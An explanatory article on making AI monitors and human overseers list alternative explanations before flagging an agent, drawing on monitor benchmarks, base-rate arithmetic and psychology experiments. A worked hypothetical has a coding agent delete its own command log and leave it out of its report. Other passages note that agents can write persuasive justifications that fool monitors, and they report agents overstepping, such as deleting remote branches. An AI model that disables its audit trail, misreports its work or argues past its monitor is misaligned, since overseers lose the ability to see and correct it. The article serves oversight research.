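# Generating alternative explanations as a safeguard for AI monitors and overseers

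## What a monitor decides and how a missing explanation distorts it

Generating alternative explanations is a proposed safeguard for people and machines that judge whether an AI system has misbehaved. Before deciding, the judge lists other possible causes of the same behaviour, including both misbehaviour and innocent causes. Psychologists and doctors have used versions of this exercise for decades, on the theory that people who have thought of one cause stop looking for others and become too sure of it. Its use with AI is recent, and much of the case for it still comes from psychology and medicine.

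Companies let AI agents write code, run commands and change files for long stretches without a person watching each step, so they need a monitor. A monitor is an AI model that reads the agent's actions, and sometimes its written reasoning, and judges whether they are suspicious. If it judges them suspicious, it raises a flag, which either blocks the action or sends the case to an overseer, a person who reviews flags or investigates how an AI system behaved.

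In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) give the monitor a task and another model's answer or step-by-step record, and ask for a verdict of misbehaviour or benign. The monitor prompt in *Back to Basics* (2026) instead asks for a suspicion score from 0 to 100. A score of 50 means the monitor has no idea, and the prompt lets the monitor treat the score as the probability of inappropriate behaviour.

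### One deletion, four causes

In a hypothetical case, a developer asks a coding agent to get a slow nightly job under ten minutes and to clear out the old scripts. The agent times each step and finds that one script, which records every command the agent runs, accounts for a third of the running time. It deletes the script and reruns the job, which now takes nine minutes. In its final report, the agent says that the job is faster and the folder is tidier, but it doesn't name the deleted script. The monitor has the request, the commands and the report.

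At least four causes fit this transcript. The agent may have wanted its later actions to go unrecorded, which would be sabotage. It may have been trying to cut latency and treated the logging as unnecessary. It may have misread the instruction and taken "old scripts" to include one that was still in use. Or the developer may have already replaced the script and wanted it gone, in which case the agent did the cleanup as instructed. Each of these is an alternative explanation to the others. The last three are benign explanations, since none involves bad intent.

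Deleting the log does harm even if the agent was only cutting latency or misreading the request, because the log is still gone. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a working monitor for the company's coding agent and lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous: it is overeager, it makes an honest mistake, text planted in a file or web page hijacks it (a prompt injection), or it is a misaligned model with a goal of its own. The monitor is meant to block the action in all four cases, and disabling logging is on its default list of things to block. Anthropic's internal log includes an incident much like the misreading above, in which a user asked for a cleanup of old branches and the agent deleted branches on the remote server when the user may have meant only local ones.

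A monitor that only has to allow or block a command can ignore most benign explanations, except genuine authorisation, which should change the verdict. The others matter more to the overseer, who later has to decide whether to reword an instruction or take a model out of service. *Back to Basics* uses a prompt that has the monitor judge what the action did and whether anyone had authorised exactly that, and then, separately, whether the evidence suggests malice or an ordinary mistake.

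### What leaving out a cause does to the probability

How much should the deletion, taken by itself, raise suspicion of sabotage? Bayes' rule answers this. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, wrote it out for any number of mutually exclusive causes:

P(sabotage | deletion) = P(sabotage) × P(deletion | sabotage) ÷ Σ [P(causeᵢ) × P(deletion | causeᵢ)]

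The top of the fraction is how common sabotage is, times how often a saboteur would delete the script. The bottom adds up the same product for every cause, sabotage included. Suppose 10,000 runs of the nightly job, with numbers invented to keep the sums round:

| Cause | Runs in which it is at work | Chance that the agent then deletes the script | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | 100 | 80% | 80 |
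| Requested cleanup | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| Cutting latency | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Misread instruction | 500 | 20% | 100 |

In the remaining 8,380 runs, the agent leaves the script alone. A monitor that considers only sabotage and requested cleanup divides 80 by 100 and estimates an 80% probability of sabotage. If it also considers latency and misreading, it divides 80 by 400 and gets 20%. Both calculations use the same transcript and the same estimate of how saboteurs behave. They differ only because the first leaves 300 deletions out of the denominator.

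The 80% figure is also badly calibrated. A monitor is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence should be true. Here the monitor would assign 80% confidence to its claim about each of the 400 deletions and be right in only 80 cases. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a Bayesian design for safer AI, makes the general point that several explanations usually fit any set of data, and that a system that fails to represent its uncertainty over them can be both wrong and overconfident.

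An obvious fix is to add an entry for "something else", a catch-all hypothesis that covers every cause not on the list. How much this helps depends on how much probability the entry gets. If the monitor with the two-cause list attributes 100 deletions to "something else", its estimate of sabotage falls from 80% to 40%, which is still twice what it should be. People tend to give the catch-all too little probability, and there are no frequency data for causes nobody has thought of. Physicists face the same problem when they decide how confident to be in an unconfirmed theory. *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) describes imagined scientists who differ only in the probability they give to unconceived alternatives and who end up with quite different confidence in the theory.

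*On Consistent and Calibrated Inference about the Parameters of Sampling Distributions* goes further and argues that a hypothesis has a defined probability only within a stated class of alternatives, not among all conceivable theories. On that view, the 20% also holds only for the four alternatives listed, which leave out prompt injection, a possibility Anthropic includes.

Correcting the monitor's estimate from 80% to 20% does not show which 80 of the 400 deletions are sabotage, because all 400 look alike so far. If the monitor flags anything above 50%, the correction removes 320 false alarms but also makes the monitor miss all 80 cases of sabotage. A sensible threshold would be lower, since a 20% chance that an agent has destroyed its own audit trail is probably worth an overseer's time. To tell the cases apart, the monitor needs evidence about which the competing explanations make different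 predictions, and writing those explanations down makes it possible to look for that evidence.

### How often a flag is right

Two rates describe a monitor's errors. Yang and colleagues define them this way:

- Miss rate = bad cases the monitor passes as harmless ÷ all bad cases
- False alarm rate = harmless cases the monitor flags ÷ all harmless cases

Many papers report recall, which is one minus the miss rate. It is easy to eliminate either misses or false alarms by allowing more of the other. For example, a monitor that flags everything never misses a bad case. Yang and colleagues saw this trade-off in most of the 22 models they tested. To judge how far to trust a flag, an overseer needs both error rates and the base rate, which is the share of bad cases among everything the monitor checks.

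Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, supply figures to work with. They built records of coding agents at work from 127 patterns of real security incidents, and had a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, judge each record step by step. On 108 bad and 108 clean records that played no part in development, it caught 95.4% of the bad ones and flagged 5.6% of the clean ones. In their larger test collection 8.1% of the records were bad. Bayes' rule then gives the share of flags that are correct:

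0.954 × 0.081 ÷ (0.954 × 0.081 + 0.056 × 0.919) ≈ 0.60

In 1,000 runs, that is about 77 correct flags and 51 false alarms. An overseer could live with this.

If one run in 1,000 is bad and the monitor stays the same, then 100 out of 100,000 runs are bad. The monitor flags about 95 of them, along with about 5,594 of the 99,900 harmless runs. Only about 1.7% of its flags are correct, even though its error rates haven't changed. OpenAI's o4-mini, which flagged runs less readily in the same tests, had a false alarm rate of only 0.9% with 88% recall, but at one bad run in 1,000, roughly nine in ten of its flags would still be wrong.

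These calculations depend on error rates that are uncertain. The 5.6% false alarm rate comes from just six flagged records out of 108 clean ones. On a larger set, Felicia and colleagues measured a false alarm rate of 36.4% and a recall of 62% for the same monitor. With those rates, only about 13% of flags would be correct, even at the 8.1% base rate. They consider the clean records in the larger set artificially hard for the monitor and trust the smaller set more, but a company's own traffic could resemble either. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, estimate that most of their human auditors' flags would also be wrong at 1% prevalence, with only about 1.6% correct. They note that honest errors look suspicious too.

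Axelsson expected that a security officer who kept checking alarms for computer break-ins and finding nothing would soon learn to ignore them all. A test in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests a similar effect, though it concerned routine requests for permission rather than flags. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which a single permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the monitor blocked 89% of the same ones. Testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts stopped only about 5%.

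All this makes benign explanations attractive. If one run in 1,000 is bad, halving the *StepShield* monitor's false alarm rate would nearly double the share of correct flags, to about 3.3%. If its miss rate were halved instead, the overseer would get two or three more correct flags among more than 5,600 and would notice no difference, even though those two or three runs may be the ones that do the damage.

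### Forms of the safeguard

The simplest form of this safeguard is to list rival causes before giving a verdict. A monitor reading the nightly-job transcript would have to write down latency, misreading and requested cleanup alongside sabotage before it produced a score. The order may matter even more for overseers. In *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas (2026) argue that an AI system's verdict can become the only hypothesis a person has in mind before they have thought of any other, so a review that looks careful considers only that one. They advise people to form their own judgement and at least one plausible alternative before seeing the AI's verdict. The paper is theoretical and reports no new experiment to support this advice.

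Listing possible causes doesn't show how likely each one is. In a separate step, the monitor assigns each cause a probability, and the probabilities must add up to 100%. This step comes closest to the table above. It also guards against treating four causes as equally likely just because there are four of them.

Another approach uses a second model to argue against the monitor's verdict. If the monitor has flagged the deletion as sabotage, the second model makes the best case for another explanation, and a person or a model then has to decide between the two. In same-context review, a variant that takes less compute, the monitor checks its own verdict in the same conversation, with its earlier reasoning still in context.

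The most laborious form is a running list of causes, which an investigator keeps while gathering evidence and revises after each finding. In the invented case, the closing report did not name the deleted file. Suppose that agents with benign reasons name the file nine times in ten and saboteurs one time in ten. Then the report omits the file in 72 of the 80 sabotage deletions and 32 of the 320 benign ones, so the omission raises the probability of sabotage from 20% to 69%. Had the report named the file, the probability would have dropped below 3%. Checking the report is quick and changes the estimate more than further thought about the deletion would, but an investigator who had considered only sabotage would have had little reason to do it.

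### Excusing the guilty

A benign explanation can remove a false alarm, but it can also excuse a real offence. Suppose the monitor takes the developer's loose phrase about old scripts as consent, and counts 500 runs as requested cleanup when the true number is 20. It then puts the probability of sabotage at 9% instead of 20%, and if it flags only actions above 10%, it lets the deletion through. The monitor had a complete list of causes but gave too much weight to one of them.

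Anthropic's monitor has shown a similar effect in use. It makes a fast first check that leans towards blocking, then a second, reasoned check of whatever the first one blocked. The second check cut false alarms on real traffic from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on a small set of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that the company examined, the monitor correctly identified the danger but then accepted a sign of approval that did not cover the action, such as a request to clean up a code change when the request never mentioned overwriting the change's history. In the second check, the monitor is prompted to reason carefully but not specifically to consider rival causes, so these results do not directly test the safeguard, though they do show where it could go wrong.

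An agent can also write a persuasive account of why an action such as a deletion was fine, so Anthropic strips out the agent's messages before the monitor reads the record. Restoring the messages and the results of the agent's commands made the monitor worse at catching overstepping. *Back to Basics* addresses this risk in the monitor's prompt, which states that benign context is unreliable and that harmless work elsewhere in a transcript does not excuse a malicious act.

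Guilty explanations have the opposite effect. A monitor that classifies the deletion as tidying without considering sabotage gives sabotage a probability of zero, which no later evidence can raise. Asking what a saboteur would have gained from a night without logs makes the monitor consider sabotage and leads it to check the commands that followed the deletion, which can catch a case it would have missed. But almost any action can be given a sinister motive with enough effort, and when only one run in 1,000 is bad, a monitor that finds such motives too readily will overwhelm its overseer with false alarms.

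## The fault-tree experiments on causes left off the list

Much of the evidence that people give "something else" too little probability goes back to an experiment about cars that won't start. Engineers often study how a complex system might break down by drawing a fault tree, a diagram that sorts possible failures into branches and then into specific faults. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) examined whether people who read a tree with a missing branch allow for what it leaves out.

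### A car with half its faults missing

The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh entry for all other problems. Specific faults, such as corroded terminals or a weak battery, were listed below the branches. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports the instructions and the results. The full tree was shown to 93 college students. Another 29 saw a pruned tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 trips delayed because a car failed to start were due to each entry on the chart, and the answers had to add up to 100. The instructions warned that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility.

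| Entry | Full tree | Starting, ignition and mischief removed | Battery, fuel and engine removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | – |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | – |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| What "all other" should have been | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

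The last row comes from the answers of the full-tree group. Those students put 39.0% on starting, ignition and mischief together, and 7.8% on other problems. Students who were not shown those three branches would therefore have put 46.8% on "all other" if they had allowed for them, but they put only 14.0% there on average. About six of the 39 percentage points from the missing branches went to "all other". The rest went to battery, fuel and engine, each of which rose by more than half. The monitor with the two-cause list also gave too little probability to unlisted causes when it judged the deleted script.

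This comparison measures only whether the groups agree with each other. Nobody counted real breakdowns, so it can't show whether any group's estimates were accurate. The full-tree group, too, may have underestimated its own catch-all category.

A second study replicated the result and also found that people who saw a pruned tree judged starting failures to be less likely overall. They didn't seem to notice what was missing, since removing large parts of the diagram hardly changed how complete people judged it to be.

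Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein then tested professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. The 13 who saw the full tree put 6.0% on other problems. The 16 who saw a tree missing the starting, ignition and mischief branches put 21.5% on other problems, when they should have put 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, which seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing probability into the catch-all and the students moved only 16%. With groups this small the difference could be luck, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports a later experiment with the same pattern, in which people who knew more about the subject were less biased by pruning but still did not fully correct for it. An overseer who knows coding agents well would probably do better than a newcomer,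 but would still be too sure of the listed causes.

### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a general account of such results. People, on their view, attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. "Death due to an accident" covers exactly the same deaths as "death due to a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident", yet people give the longer description a higher probability. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, write the rule for a choice between two hypotheses, exactly one of which is true, as:

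P(A rather than B) = s(A) ÷ [s(A) + s(B)]

Here s(A) is the support for A, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. It may reflect real frequency data or just an impression of how typical the case looks. So far this resembles Bayes' rule. The difference lies in how people handle a broad hypothesis. If B is a loose phrase that covers B₁ and B₂, its support is usually smaller than the support of its parts added together:

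s(B) ≤ s(B₁) + s(B₂)

Splitting a hypothesis into parts, which psychologists call unpacking, tends to raise the total probability people assign to it. Tversky and Koehler gave two reasons for this. Seeing the parts may remind a person of a possibility they had overlooked, and listing a possibility separately makes it seem more likely even if they had already thought of it.

In the deleted-script example, suppose an overseer's impressions match the invented counts, so that sabotage has a support of 8, requested cleanup 2, cutting latency 20 and a misread instruction 10. If the overseer weighs sabotage against the other three by name and gives each its full support, the probability of sabotage is 8 ÷ (8 + 32), or 20%. If the overseer instead weighs it against "some innocent reason", and that phrase gets only half the support of its parts, the probability rises to 8 ÷ (8 + 16), or 33%, on the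 same evidence.

The same discount produces totals that cannot be right. Let four overseers each judge one cause against "anything else", all with the discount of one half:

- Sabotage: 8 ÷ (8 + 16) = 33%
- Requested cleanup: 2 ÷ (2 + 19) = 10%
- Cutting latency: 20 ÷ (20 + 10) = 67%
- Misread instruction: 10 ÷ (10 + 15) = 40%

These add up to 150%, although only one of the four can be the cause. With only two possibilities, there is nothing left to unpack, so the theory predicts a total of 100%.

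Koehler and colleagues argue that the discount grows as the evidence for the main hypothesis gets stronger, because a person with a good candidate puts less effort into breaking the catch-all into separate causes. They write the fraction of support that the catch-all keeps as w = 1 − b × s(A), where s(A) is the support for the main hypothesis and b is a positive constant. If b is 0.02, the overseer's probability of sabotage starts at 8 ÷ (8 + 0.84 × 32), or 23%. If further evidence doubles the support for all four causes, the probability should stay at 23%, but in this model it rises to 27%.

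They tested the prediction with two crime stories, one about embezzlement and one about a murder, each with four suspects of whom exactly one was guilty. Sixty people judged the probability of guilt for two suspects per story, first after a short introduction and again after reading more incriminating material. The average probabilities for the four suspects added up to 167% at first and 194% later in the embezzlement case, and to 143% and then 181% in the murder case. The only suspect whose probability fell was an artist who had acquired an alibi.

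Those participants never had to judge all four suspects, so they may have had no reason to check that their probabilities added up to 100%. Koehler and colleagues respond by citing an older experiment by Robinson and Hastie (1985), in which each person judged every suspect in a story. When a clue pointed to one suspect, people mostly raised that suspect's probability and left the others unchanged. The totals came to roughly 150%, 250% and 430% after zero, two and four incriminating clues. An overseer who reads a transcript and raises the probability of sabotage at each odd command, without lowering the probability of other explanations, would also end up with a total above 100%.

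In another of their experiments, naming the alternatives in the question reduced the overestimates. People read a short sketch of a student and judged the chance that the student majored in, for example, economics. One version of the question gave the alternative as "another social science", and the other listed political science, psychology or sociology by name. Averaged over the sketches, the probabilities for the four majors added up to about 163% in the first version and 143% in the second, so naming the alternatives removed about a third of the excess over 100%.

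Koehler and colleagues guess that the rest remained because people merge the alternatives into one blurred composite and then judge how well the evidence fits it. If the thief must have moved heavy goods and one of the other suspects has a bad back, that clue should count against that suspect, but people overlook it because the composite suspect has no back trouble. In the nightly-job case, the agent timed each step before it deleted anything, which is good evidence for the latency explanation in particular. A monitor that considered only a vague "innocent reason" could easily give that evidence no weight.

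### Physicians and the diagnosis not named

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory on people who estimate such probabilities in their work. They gave 59 junior hospital doctors at Stanford a short case about a 22-year-old woman with 12 hours of pain in the lower right abdomen. Half the doctors, chosen at random, assigned probabilities to gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half's list also included appendicitis, a kidney infection (pyelonephritis) and pelvic inflammatory disease. All the doctors knew that the patient had only one condition and that their probabilities should add up to 100%.

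Doctors with the short list put 50% on "none of the above". Doctors with the long list put a total of 69% on the same possibilities, which were now divided into three added diagnoses and whatever remained. Gastroenteritis was on both lists, but the longer list cut its probability by about half, from 31% to 16%. The doctors neglected the catch-all less than the students had with the cars, perhaps because appendicitis is hard to overlook in a patient with this pain.

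Redelmeier and colleagues described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each to estimate the chance of one of four outcomes. The average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for surviving longer than ten. These add up to 164% instead of 100%. Forgetting cannot explain the excess, because every physician knows that a patient may live for two years or for twelve. Each group gave too much weight to the period its question mentioned.

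Redelmeier and colleagues tested whether people just overrate whatever they have to evaluate. They gave 149 medical students in Toronto the same patient case and asked half of them for the chance that he would survive the hospital stay and half for the chance that he would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. If people inflated every hypothesis they evaluated, this total should also have gone over 100%.

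The effect also appeared in decisions. Another 148 students read about a woman with lupus, a fever and a headache, and were told that many diagnoses were possible. Half were given only sinusitis as an example, and the other half were given sinusitis and four more serious conditions. In the first group, 20% thought a head scan was appropriate, compared with 32% in the second. Redelmeier and colleagues conclude that unpacking the alternatives to a favoured hypothesis may help reduce overconfidence, and they advise doctors to compare possibilities at the same level of detail. They did not test whether following this advice improves doctors' diagnoses, and the four experiments do not show that answers given after the longer lists were more accurate.

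### Where the causes come from

In all of these studies, the experimenter wrote the list of causes. An overseer reading a strange transcript usually has to think of the causes unaided, and support theory does not describe how people do that.

Gettys and Fisher, who studied this step in the late 1970s, proposed that people search memory for new hypotheses mostly when fresh evidence makes their current ones look implausible. If they are right, an investigator whose first idea keeps fitting the facts may never look for another, even when many others would fit too. Dougherty and Hunter (2003) connected the number of alternatives a person considers to working memory, the limited store for what someone is currently thinking about. People with more working memory gave probability judgments that came closer to adding up to 100%. Pham and colleagues draw on that work to argue that a person under time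 pressure or mental load can keep only a few alternatives active. Overseers with a long queue of flags face both time pressure and mental load.

HyGene, a computer model that Thomas and colleagues published in 2008, combines these ideas. Its name is short for hypothesis generation. Applied to an overseer who has just read the record of the deleted script, it runs like this:

1. The facts in the record serve as a cue to memory. Each stored memory of an earlier case becomes active to the degree that it resembles the record, and weakly active memories play no further part.
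2. The active memories blend into a rough composite of the kind of case this seems to be.
3. The composite serves as a second cue, this time to the causes that the overseer knows about. Causes come up one at a time, and a new one gets into working memory only if it matches better than the weakest cause already there. After a number of failed attempts the search stops.
4. The judged probability of a cause is its strength in memory divided by the summed strength of all the causes now in working memory.
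5. Those causes guide what the overseer looks at next, and whatever turns up starts the process again.

The error appears in the fourth step. If the earlier numbers are treated as memory strengths, an overseer who thinks of only sabotage and requested cleanup arrives at 80%, the same as the monitor with the two-cause list. If the overseer also thinks of latency, the answer is 8 ÷ (8 + 2 + 20), or 27%. A cause that never reaches working memory adds nothing to the denominator, so in this model neglect of the catch-all follows from how people retrieve and compare causes, without a separate bias. The first step also suggests that recent experience matters a great deal, because someone who has spent a month reviewing staged sabotage has many memories that resemble a missing log.

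A shortage of ideas may not be the whole difficulty, because giving people a list of alternatives did not clearly help in one experiment. Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022) report it as the first of three in *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*. In it, 194 family doctors in England each read two cases, typed a diagnosis and rated their certainty from 0 to 10. In one of the two cases, they then had to look at a list of 18 or 23 possible diagnoses for at least ten seconds. Afterwards they received ambiguous new information and rated their certainty again. It fell by 0.99 points with the list and 0.72 without it, a difference that could be chance. They changed their diagnosis in 50% of cases with the list and 47% without.

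Across the three experiments, Kourtidis and colleagues found no clear and consistent effect of the suggestions. They also note that a doctor who sees the favoured diagnosis among the suggestions may take this as confirmation. The doctors in these experiments only had to read the list, whereas the Stanford doctors had to put a number on every entry. This may well explain the different outcomes, although, among other differences, the Stanford doctors had not committed themselves to a diagnosis beforehand. If so, a monitor's prompt might work better if it asked for a probability for each cause instead of only listing the causes.

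### Other ways to read the results

Not everyone accepts the availability explanation, which is that the fault-tree students forgot the missing faults or paid them too little attention. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) compares it with two other explanations, ambiguity and credibility.

Ambiguity arises when a fault could belong to more than one branch. A bad connection between the battery and the starter motor, for example, could belong to either system. When the starting branch is removed from the chart, a sensible person may file such faults under "battery", which raises the battery figure even though nobody has forgotten anything. This could account for some of the shift in the car study, where the systems share cables and switches. It explains the physicians' results much less well, because appendicitis is not a kind of gastroenteritis, and it doesn't explain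 the result for the heart patient, whose possible survival times have exact boundaries. Explanations of an agent's behaviour are more like the car faults because they can overlap. An agent that cuts latency because it took "get the job under ten minutes" too literally has arguably also misread its instructions. A monitor with only one of those two explanations on its list would probably file the case under that one.

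Credibility is about trust in whoever drew the chart. The instructions in the car study described the three or six named branches as "major deficiencies", so a student could reasonably infer that anything left out was minor and assign it a low probability. This explanation deserves to be taken seriously, since the students had no reason to expect that the experimenters had removed the battery. Redelmeier and colleagues considered a version of the objection, that a request to evaluate a hypothesis suggests it is not improbable. They reply that the physicians in Tel Aviv knew that colleagues were evaluating other outcomes, and that the effect had also appeared in non-medical problems where participants knew that the hypothesis had been picked by chance. Trust in the list may therefore inflate the car results, but it cannot fully explain the effect.

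A harder objection comes from Fox and Clemen (2005), who found in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* that people's probability judgments lean towards equal shares for all the listed events. They suppose that people start by giving every event the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. They call the result partition dependence, because the judgments depend on how someone has divided up the possibilities.

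The Stanford figures fit this explanation closely. Equal shares would be 33% each on the short list of three entries and 17% each on the long list of six, and the doctors gave gastroenteritis 31% and 16%. The paper's other results do not rule it out either. Someone who judges a single outcome against its opposite would start from 50%, which pushes the total for four outcomes above 100% and leaves the total for two outcomes at 100%, as Redelmeier and colleagues observed. The first pruned car tree is a better test because it had four entries, so even a student who knew nothing and divided the probability equally would have put 25% on "all other problems". The students put 14% on it, so something besides even spreading must have lowered their estimate.

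A later replication, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, supports partition dependence but finds that it depends on context more than expected. Both processes are probably at work, in proportions that vary with the task and with how much people know. A longer list is better if the main problem is that causes don't come to mind. But if people mostly divide probability evenly among the entries, a longer list just moves the answer towards whichever side has more of them, which gives the person who writes the list a good deal of power over the verdict.

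### What a longer list costs

In the original car study, Fischhoff and colleagues found that people rated a branch as more important when it was split into two, even though the two branches covered the same faults.

Suppose an overseer's estimates land halfway between the right answer and equal shares. With the four causes of the deletion, sabotage should get 20% and an equal share is 25%, so the overseer estimates 22.5%. A cautious colleague then divides sabotage into three entries: the agent wanted to hide something it had already done, it was preparing for something later, or it was testing whether anyone checks the logs. Three of the six entries are now sabotage, so equal shares would give it 50%, and the overseer's estimate rises to 35% on the same evidence. If the colleague had instead divided the misread instruction into three, the estimate would have dropped to about 18%.

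Listing a cause separately raises its judged probability most when the cause is remote, because that probability starts out lowest. Slovic and colleagues describe how researchers in recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from different organisms, publicly raised the remote risk that newly created organisms might escape. The scientists were praised at first. But discussing the scenarios made them easier to imagine, many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical, and leaders in the field soon regretted raising them. A monitor whose prompt names an exotic form of sabotage in every case could likewise come to overestimate how likely it is.

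Unpacking a category doesn't always make it seem more likely. Hadjichristidis and colleagues reported in 1999 that the effect can fail when the listed parts are unlikely. A person who reads "a misread instruction, such as one garbled by a rare encoding error" may think of the encoding error, find it far-fetched and judge the whole category less likely. A list of weak excuses could therefore make an innocent agent look guiltier than no list at all.

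Requiring answers to add up to 100, as the car study did, limits some of the damage, because a remote cause can then gain only what another cause loses. But the result can still depend on how finely the list divides each side. To address this, a monitor's designer would have to keep the entries at a similar level of detail, as Redelmeier and colleagues advise, and could compare the verdicts from two differently divided lists on the same transcript. If splitting one entry moves a case across the threshold for a flag, the flag depends more on the list than on the agent's behaviour. The psychologists who told people to consider the opposite avoided long lists and asked for a reason why the first answer might be wrong. Researchers who correct a language model's confidence by scoring rival answers also have to choose which rivals to include.

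## Experiments that told people to consider the opposite

Writing down why one's answer could be wrong is a much shorter exercise than filling in a fault tree. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested this shorter exercise in *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), using general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome.

In the first experiment, 73 paid volunteers answered ten questions by choosing an answer and giving a probability between 50% and 100% that it was right. For ten more questions, they first had to fill in a table with every reason they could find for and against each answer, including vague memories and gut feelings. Without the table, they were right 62.9% of the time and 72.0% confident on average, so they were overconfident by 9.1 percentage points. With it, they were right 66.9% of the time and 69.7%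 confident, and their overconfidence fell to 2.8 points.

Practice or extra effort could have produced this, since the table always came second and took about three minutes a question. So Koriat and colleagues ran another experiment, with 200 people. Everyone answered 30 questions without giving reasons and 30 with them, and this time they chose an answer before writing anything. The groups differed only in what they had to write:

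| What people wrote | Overconfidence without reasons | Overconfidence with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Best reason for their answer | 9.8 points | 9.4 points |
| Best reason against their answer | 7.4 points | 5.2 points |
| One reason of each kind | 6.7 points | 5.7 points |

Writing a reason against their answer helped people most. It improved their calibration by more than chance would easily explain, though the drop in average overconfidence, taken alone, could still be due to chance. People who wrote a reason for their answer barely changed, probably because they were already thinking of such reasons. If practice or effort had caused the improvement, this group should have improved too.

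People found it hard to argue against themselves. Koriat and colleagues excluded 11 of the 66 people asked to give reasons against their own answer, because those 11 wrote only or mostly reasons in favour of it. The result held when they were included. Anyone who adds this request to a monitor's prompt should check that the monitor produces a counterargument.

Koriat and colleagues had also expected people who gave one reason for and one against to improve, but they did not. Their reason against was often just a qualification of their reason for. An overseer might similarly write that the agent deleted its log to hide something, "although the log was slow", and so treat the slow log as a qualification when it is a separate explanation for the deletion. Another 44 people wrote both reasons before choosing an answer, and they did not improve either. A prompt that asks for points on both sides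 may well help less than one that asks only for the counterargument, even though it sounds fairer.

People in the first experiment also rated the strength of their reasons. Their confidence rose with the strength of the first reason for the chosen answer (a correlation of 0.66) but was unrelated to the strength of the first reason against it (−0.02). The exercise seems to have lowered confidence about as much when the counterargument was weak as when it was strong. The same effect in a monitor would work like a higher threshold for flags and would not help it tell sabotage from tidying.

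*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments in which making people consider the opposite corrected their bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. One looked at how people with firm views on capital punishment took in new evidence about it, and the other at how people test a first impression of someone's personality. People who think they are already being fair see nothing to change when told to be fair. Considering the opposite gives them a specific question to answer, such as whether they would have rated a study as highly if its results had come out the other way. In the nightly-job case, an overseer who takes the missing file name as a sign of guilt would have to ask whether naming the file would have counted as a sign of innocence.

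Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that even experts were less influenced by a suggested number in their estimates when they were first asked specifically to list arguments against it.

### Why explaining one hypothesis raises belief in it

Asking someone to justify a verdict can make them surer of it. In an experiment by Ross and colleagues (1977), people read the case history of a psychiatric patient and explained why some later event, such as suicide, might have happened. They knew the event was hypothetical but still thought it more likely than people who had not explained it did. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, review many such results, including one in which the extra confidence remained a week later.

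Derek Koehler proposed a cause in 1991. To explain a hypothesis, a person has to temporarily assume that it is true. While doing so, they look for evidence that fits and read ambiguous facts in its favour. The hypothesis then seems to fit the evidence well, which they take as a sign that it is probable. In terms of Bayes' rule, they have worked out how likely the deletion would be if the agent were a saboteur, but not how likely it would be under any other cause.

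The request "explain why this action is suspicious" is therefore very different from "explain what else could have caused this action". Both produce a paragraph of careful-looking reasoning, but if Koehler is right, the first makes the reader more confident in the flag whether or not the flag is correct.

Hirt and Markman tested whether a second explanation undoes the effect of the first, and whether it has to be the opposite of the first to do so. They gave 307 students the records of a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter, including four answers from each on a test of risk-taking. Each firefighter gave two risky answers and two cautious ones, so the records showed no link between risk-taking and success. Some students then explained either why risk-taking might help a firefighter, why it might hurt, or why it might make no difference. Others explained two of these in turn, and a control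 group did maths problems. Finally, everyone rated the true relationship between risk-taking and success on a scale from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive), with 7 for no relationship.

Students who had explained only a benefit gave an average answer of 10.1, those who had explained only a harm averaged 5.9, and the control group averaged 8.2. All the groups that explained two relationships averaged between 8.2 and 8.9, regardless of which two they explained or in what order. Explaining "no difference" after "harm" worked as well as explaining "benefit" after "harm".

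Hirt and Markman conclude that giving a second explanation gets people to think of further possibilities on their own. If the students had simply averaged their two explanations, those who explained "harm" and "no difference" should have given lower ratings than those who explained "benefit" and "no difference", but they did not. When they justified their ratings, the students were also about as likely to mention a relationship they had not explained as one they had. An overseer who thinks of one plausible explanation other than sabotage may then find the next one more easily.

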